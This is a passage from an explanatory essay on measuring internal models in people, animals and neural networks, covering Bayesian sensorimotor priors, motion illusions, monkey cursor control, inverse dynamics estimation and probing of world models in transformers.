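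One reply is that the principle is a general framework, like the principles of mechanics, and was never supposed to explain this. On this view, the claim that brains learn by reducing prediction errors is a separate hypothesis that experiments can test. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it grants Byrnes's point that the hypothesis about brains needs evidence beyond the fact that an animal stays alive.

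Critics also say that supporters of the free energy principle confuse the map with the territory, mistaking a feature of the scientist's description for a feature of the organism. An astronomer describes a planet's orbit with differential equations, but the planet does not solve them. In the same way, a biologist might describe a bacterium as inferring the state of its surroundings although it infers nothing. Ramstead, Friston and others reject this criticism, arguing that the principle is a map of things that themselves behave as if they were maps. Unlike a planet, an organism has internal states that carry information about what is outside and help it to act accordingly.

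That difference is real for an organism that tracks its surroundings, as the detective does. But the answer depends mostly on the phrase "as if", which by itself also applies to the doorstop. Ramstead and colleagues' view that an organism's behaviour entails a generative model, which its brain states do not encode, fits an as-if reading. On that reading there is no error for the critics to identify, but the principle also does not show that anything in the organism corresponds to P.

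The theorem about general agents depends less on the observer. Given a description of the environment's states, its transition probabilities are a matter of fact, and so is whether the agent's choices determine them. But Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Two agents could behave identically even if only one of them stores an explicit model. Suppose one stores a machine's staying probability, 0.9, and uses it to work out its answer to each goal, while the other has an enormous table of the right first action for every goal and history. An outsider could recover 0.9 from the behaviour of either. If the machine wore out and its staying probability fell to 0.8, the first agent could correct all its answers by changing one number, whereas the second would have to correct its table entry by entry. The difference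 therefore appears when the agents have to relearn, or when somebody alters their internals, as researchers do when they try to measure the internal models of neural networks.

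## Measuring the internal models of people, animals and neural networks

An observer who sees only what an agent does has to guess the agent's model, P, and often the real process, P*, as well. Experimenters can choose P* themselves, for example by deciding where a cursor appears, how a device responds to a monkey's neurons, or which hidden process generates a neural network's training data. They still have to infer P, and every method requires assumptions about how the subject uses its model.

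### Learned priors in reaching

Körding and Wolpert (2004), in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, gave ten people a prior to learn. Each person reached towards a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor represented their fingertip. On each trial, the experimenters shifted the cursor to the right of the real finger by a distance drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the cursor appeared for a tenth of a second as a sharp dot, a moderately blurred cloud or a very blurred one, and on some trials it did not appear at all. People saw where the cursor ended up only on trials with the sharp dot. They each made 2,000 reaches, and none reported noticing the shift.

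On trials without a flash, people pointed an average of 0.97 cm to the left of the target, so they had learned the mean. When there was a flash, Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

estimated shift = w × 1 cm + (1 − w) × sensed shift, where w = σ² / (σ² + 0.5²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the person's visual error, which Körding and Wolpert estimated from the responses. For a sensed shift of 2 cm, the formula gives the following estimates.

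| Flash | σ (cm) | Weight on the prior (w) | Estimated shift (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.66 |
| Moderately blurred | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Very blurred | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| None | – | 1 | 1 |

People relied more on the prior as the blur increased. They would not have done this if they had simply trusted the flash, because they would then have estimated 2 cm whenever it appeared. Nor would they have done it if they had memorised a correction for each flash position, because they could have learned that correction only from the sharp trials and would have corrected by the same amount when the flash was blurred.

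Körding and Wolpert also worked backwards from each person's errors to the prior that would produce them, and found priors close to the real one. The match in centre and shape is informative, but the match in width is not an independent result. To estimate σ, they had assumed that the person's prior had the real standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Someone whose prior was twice as wide and whose visual errors were twice as large would have had the same w and responded in the same way. Körding and Wolpert claim only a qualitative match with Bayesian inference. To show that people were optimal, they would have needed to measure visual uncertainty before it combined with any prior, and even an untrained person brings an unknown prior to the task. (Turnham, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Inferring Visuomotor Priors for Sensorimotor Learning*, developed a way to estimate people's priors about how the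 seen position of the hand relates to its real position.)

Six other people practised with shifts that fell into two clusters 4 cm apart. After 4,000 reaches over two days, their responses fitted a prior with two peaks 4.8 cm apart (standard error 0.8 cm).

### Motion illusions and a prior for slow speeds

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, looked for a prior that would make known errors of perception reasonable, rather than imposing one. When a straight edge moves, its image reveals only the motion perpendicular to the edge, so many velocities fit the image. Their ideal observer assumes that image measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more probable than fast motion, then calculates the exact posterior over velocities.

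At low contrast the image provides less information, so the prior for slow speeds has more influence and motion should look slower. Suppose a pattern moves at 10 degrees per second. If the uncertainty from the image is half as wide as the prior, the estimate is 8 degrees per second, and if the two are equally wide, it is 5. Experiments had already found that low-contrast patterns look slower, which may be why drivers speed up in fog.

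The same prior explains why a thin rhombus that moves horizontally appears to move diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one appears to move almost horizontally. The sides of the thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they provide nearly the same information and leave a wide range of velocities possible. The prior favours the slowest of these, which is diagonal. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of low-contrast rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a mouse. The ideal observer fitted their answers well with one free parameter, the ratio of the measurement noise to the width of the prior. Making this ratio ten times larger or smaller did not change the predicted pattern, and no value would make the model predict that people see thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones.

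The model also reproduced the main results of several published experiments, although Weiss and colleagues adjusted the ratio by hand for each one. They needed a more elaborate version to predict exactly how perceived speed depends on contrast.

In a commentary in the same issue, Geisler wrote that these illusions may be exactly what one would expect from a rational perceptual system. His claim concerns the exact posterior under the viewer's own model. Weiss and colleagues say they have no direct evidence, from theory or measurement, that real image velocities follow their prior. If the velocities do follow it, viewers have these illusions even though their estimates are the best possible on average. If they don't, viewers are reasoning correctly from a false model. The three people's answers would be the same either way, so finding out which is true would require measuring the velocities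 that people's eyes encounter.

### Monkeys controlling a cursor

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, had a P* that they knew exactly, because they had written it. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to targets on a screen using only the activity of neurons in the motor cortex. A computer converted the activity into movement by the rule

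xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b,

where xₜ is the cursor's position and velocity, uₜ is the recorded activity, and the experimenters set A, B and b. The monkeys were good at the task. They reached nearly every target, in less than a second on average, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

A monkey sees the cursor with a delay of 100 to 133 milliseconds, so to steer well it has to predict where the cursor is now. The monkeys' commands pointed closer to the target when measured from the cursor's current position than from the position they could see. Golub and colleagues therefore assumed that each monkey predicts the cursor with a rule of the same form as the computer's, but possibly different numbers, and aims straight at the target from the predicted position. They searched for the numbers that made the recorded activity most consistent with this assumption.

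The estimated models differed from the real device. A monkey often aimed straight at the target according to its own estimated model, while the real cursor was going somewhere else. The mismatch explained 70 per cent of one monkey's aiming errors and 59 per cent of the other's. It also helped explain why the monkeys had trouble controlling speed, since the cursor moved faster than they intended when they wanted it still and slower when they wanted it to move.

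A flexible enough model might make any activity look sensible, so Golub and colleagues tested their models on trials they had not used for fitting. They also scrambled the neural activity in a way that left the cursor's movements unchanged, and models fitted to the scrambled data no longer explained the errors. Finally, they simulated a monkey that had the correct model and neurons as noisy as the real ones. The correct model fitted the simulated activity better than the estimated model did, whereas the estimated model fitted the real activity better.

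In 36 further experiments with one of the monkeys, the researchers changed the device partway through. The monkey's estimated model gradually moved towards the new device, and moved back when they restored the old one, so the monkey was learning. Some mismatch remained each time, so it had not fully learned either device.

The result depends on the assumption that the monkeys aim straight at the target. A monkey that preferred a curved path would appear to have a false model. Golub and colleagues also do not say where in the brain the model is. They recorded from an area that probably receives the results of the prediction, and their internal model is a statistical summary of what the monkey's commands seem intended to do.

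### Noise and wrong models

People and animals respond differently from trial to trial even when an experimenter keeps the stimulus as constant as possible. Many theories attribute this variability to noise in the brain. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that suboptimal inference is another major source.

A wrong model can make responses vary, rather than produce the same error every time. Suppose the two-state machine stays in state A for three steps, and the agent and the engineer each name the more likely state after the third reading. The engineer, who uses a staying probability of 0.9, always names the state that most of the readings indicate, and so wrongly names B in 10 per cent of these trials. The agent, which assumes 0.7, always names the state that the last reading indicates, and is wrong in 20 per cent of them. Neither adds any noise of its own, but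 more of the sensor's errors affect the agent's answers.

Suppose an experimenter sees only the agent's answers and assumes the agent has the right model. To explain the 20 per cent error rate, the experimenter would have to conclude that the sensor is right about 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 80 per cent. Beck and colleagues say their view explains why our senses sometimes seem surprisingly unreliable.

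Some later studies support them. The fits in *A Bayesian Attractor Model for Perceptual Decision Making* suggested that subjects' generative models underestimated the noise in what they saw. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* found participants "strikingly suboptimal" at combining a prior with the position of a cloud of dots, and considered whether they allowed for their own visual errors but ignored the scatter of the dots. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which people judged the average orientation of several striped patterns. They hypothesized that people allow for noise in their senses but not for the noise they add when combining several pieces of information.

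But someone with the right model can also make suboptimal inferences by calculating imprecisely. According to a note from the Drugowitsch Lab (2016), a study by Jan Drugowitsch, Valentin Wyart and others identified inference as the main source of variability in behaviour, ahead of noise in the senses or in the choice of action. This alone does not show that people's models are wrong. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) showed people the prior distribution so that they did not have to learn it. Their responses still varied, mainly because their estimates of the prior's parameters were noisy and their decision process was variable.

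Repeating exactly the same stimulus, down to each dot, could separate the two explanations. People using a fixed but wrong model would give the same answer each time, while imprecise calculation would make their answers vary. The test would be less clear if people learned between trials or if their senses were very noisy.

### Estimating beliefs about dynamics from actions

Golub and colleagues had recordings of neurons. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimated people's models from their actions alone. They assume that a person acts nearly as well as possible according to a model T of how the world responds:

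probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(value(s, a)),

value(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Most earlier methods put the real dynamics in place of T and solve for the rewards. Reddy and colleagues do the opposite, using tasks with known rewards to solve for T.

If researchers watched someone perform only one task, they could explain anything the person did by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal, which would fit perfectly but be useless. They therefore use several tasks, since the same beliefs have to explain how the person pursues different goals. They can also restrict the search to models in which each action has the real effect of some action, possibly a different one.

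In one simulation, a user moved a dot with arrow keys that controlled its acceleration, but believed that the keys controlled its velocity and that the dot had no inertia, so the dot kept overshooting its target. The method recovered these beliefs. In another simulation, with a seven-by-seven grid and scrambled controls, the estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks increased.

Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often. The researchers searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for those under which the players' actions would have made most sense. They concluded that the players were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

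To test this, the researchers used the estimated model to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the computer used the model to estimate what the player expected to happen, then chose the action that would come closest to producing it in the real game. With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. They also agreed more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.8 without help.

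This shows that the estimated model is useful, but it is weaker evidence that players held a false belief about speed. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might press the same keys at the same times. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would make the game easier for that person too. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too demanding. The study also provides little evidence about differences between individuals, because the model used to help each player came from the pooled attempts of earlier players.

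### False beliefs and unusual preferences

The problem was manageable because the players' goal was known. Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the correct model is usually too difficult in that case.

In the two-state machine example, an observer who sees someone press the reset button cannot tell whether that person has a false belief about the machine or an unusual attitude to the 0.3-point penalty for pressing. After the readings "A", "A", "B", the agent that assumes a staying probability of 0.7 presses the button, while the engineer waits. But if the engineer counted the penalty as only 0.25 points, pressing would be worth 0.55 points and waiting 0.53, so the engineer would press too.

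More observations can help an observer distinguish the agent from the engineer with the lower cost. After three readings of "A", the agent would press for a bonus of more than 0.09 points, while the engineer would need more than 0.17. However, this difference distinguishes them only if the observer knows how much each values the bonus.

*An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) models a driver as an active inference agent with beliefs about how traffic behaves and preferences about where to be in it. Wei and colleagues estimated both from drivers' acceleration in 1,254 drone recordings, averaging 14 seconds, of cars following other cars on a Chinese highway. They describe the parameters as "fundamentally unidentifiable" because infinitely many combinations of beliefs and preferences may fit equally well. For example, a driver who stays close to the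 car in front may like a small gap, or may expect the gap to grow.

Their solution was to favour parameters that also predicted the real traffic well. The fitted driver was most comfortable about 18 metres behind the car in front, with both cars at the same speed. It predicted real drivers' acceleration better than a standard rule-based model did, and the fitted preferences look reasonable. But the method assumes much of what one might want to find out, because it pulls the driver's P towards P*. A driver who expected gaps to grow faster than they do would tend to be fitted as someone who likes to drive close to other cars.

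*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) treats the problem as Bayesian inference about another agent's goal and beliefs together. In simplified form,

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) P(beliefs) P(actions | goal, beliefs).

If two combinations of goal and beliefs give an agent's actions the same probability, observing more of those actions will not distinguish between them. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the agent knows the true state of its environment.

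Experimenters can sometimes ask a person for a prediction instead of watching what the person does. A driver who says the gap will be 30 metres in five seconds reveals a belief, provided the driver has no reason to mislead and the prediction comes from the same model that guides the driving.

### Belief states in transformers

A neural network trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence has an internal model that is easier to measure than a person's or an animal's. Its output is a forecast with no preferences mixed in, and researchers can record all of its internal activity.

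Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on only the symbols produced by hidden processes that the researchers had written themselves. Since the researchers knew P*, they could run the Bayes filter on any sequence to calculate the reference posterior over the hidden states. They then looked for these probabilities in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

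Their first process had three hidden states and three symbols. The reference posterior after each sequence consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points for all sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the network's 64 numbers that came closest to the three probabilities, and these sums reproduced the fractal when plotted.

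A regression with 64 inputs might find such a pattern by chance, so they fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, where it still worked. When they shuffled the posteriors so that each belonged to the wrong sequence, the pattern disappeared. The pattern also emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

Beliefs can contain more than a prediction of the next symbol, so one could still suspect that the regression had found only the network's prediction. A simple process from the same paper illustrates the difference. It produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose you start watching at an unknown point. If you see "0", "1", the next digit must be the random one and the digit after it must be 0. If you see "1", "0", the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with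 probability 0.75. A good predictor has to distinguish the two situations now because they lead to different predictions one step later.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between the belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). They matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. No single layer contained the full pattern, but the layers together did.

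These networks therefore contain information close to the reference posterior, although nobody gave them the hidden states. This doesn't mean that they have identified the true hidden states, because, as Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same symbols. Shai and colleagues expect networks to reflect the smallest of these processes. The two-state machine and its four-condition alternative, for example, generate the same symbols. Before each new reading, the probability of each condition is a fixed fraction of the probability of A or of B, so a linear regression that recovers the probabilities of A and B would recover those of the four conditions equally well.

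Shai and colleagues also did not establish how the networks use this information, or test whether they contain a mechanism that carries out Bayesian updates. To show that a network relies on the representation, researchers would need to alter the representation and check whether the network's predictions change as Bayes' rule implies.

The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Nobody can calculate the reference posterior for natural language. It would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store it only in compressed form.

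### Good predictions from an incoherent map

In larger problems, a network can predict well without having a coherent model. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using maps, games and logic puzzles. In each case, the real process is a *deterministic finite automaton*, which has a finite number of states, and rules that determine which moves are allowed in each state and where each move leads. For a taxi in a city, the states are intersections and the moves are turns.

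Checking whether each predicted move is legal can be misleading. Suppose a city is a square grid of 100 by 100 intersections, and a taxi is equally likely to be at any of them. A predictor that picks north, south, east or west at random, without keeping track of the taxi, suggests a legal move 99 per cent of the time, because the only illegal moves are those that leave the city.

Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes them as checking whether a model merges histories that lead to the same state and separates histories with different possible futures. In the *compression* test, if two routes end at the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, if two routes end at different intersections, the network should identify continuations that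 are legal after one but not the other. Because the random predictor treats all histories alike, it passes the compression test perfectly and fails the distinction test completely.

The networks gave good directions for taxi rides even though the map implied by their output was incoherent. The incoherence mattered when the task changed slightly and the taxi had to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues say the incoherence is also a problem for scientists who hope to learn about the world from a network's internal model. Their tests require a known automaton, so they do not yet apply where the real process is more complicated or unknown.

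The tests also require the tester to choose a probability threshold below which a continuation counts as illegal, because a network gives almost every continuation some probability. The result may depend on that threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work with a method that avoids such thresholds and uses adversarial sequences, which are chosen to expose errors. In the grid city, an adversary would steer the taxi to the edge, where the random predictor suggests an illegal move at least a quarter of the time.

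The 2026 paper also warns that probes, such as Shai and colleagues' regression, can wrongly suggest that a network's model is sound. Researchers have disagreed, for example, about a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Some found the state of the board in the network's activations and argued that it uses this information to choose its moves. Others concluded that its model of the game is fragmented.

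These findings are compatible, because a probe can recover the board accurately on average even if the network handles some positions by separate, unreliable rules. The networks that Shai and colleagues studied had only a few hidden states to track and plenty of training data. A network trained on taxi routes has to track many intersections, and its data may include few routes on which two of them differ, so it has less opportunity to learn the distinctions that a detour requires.
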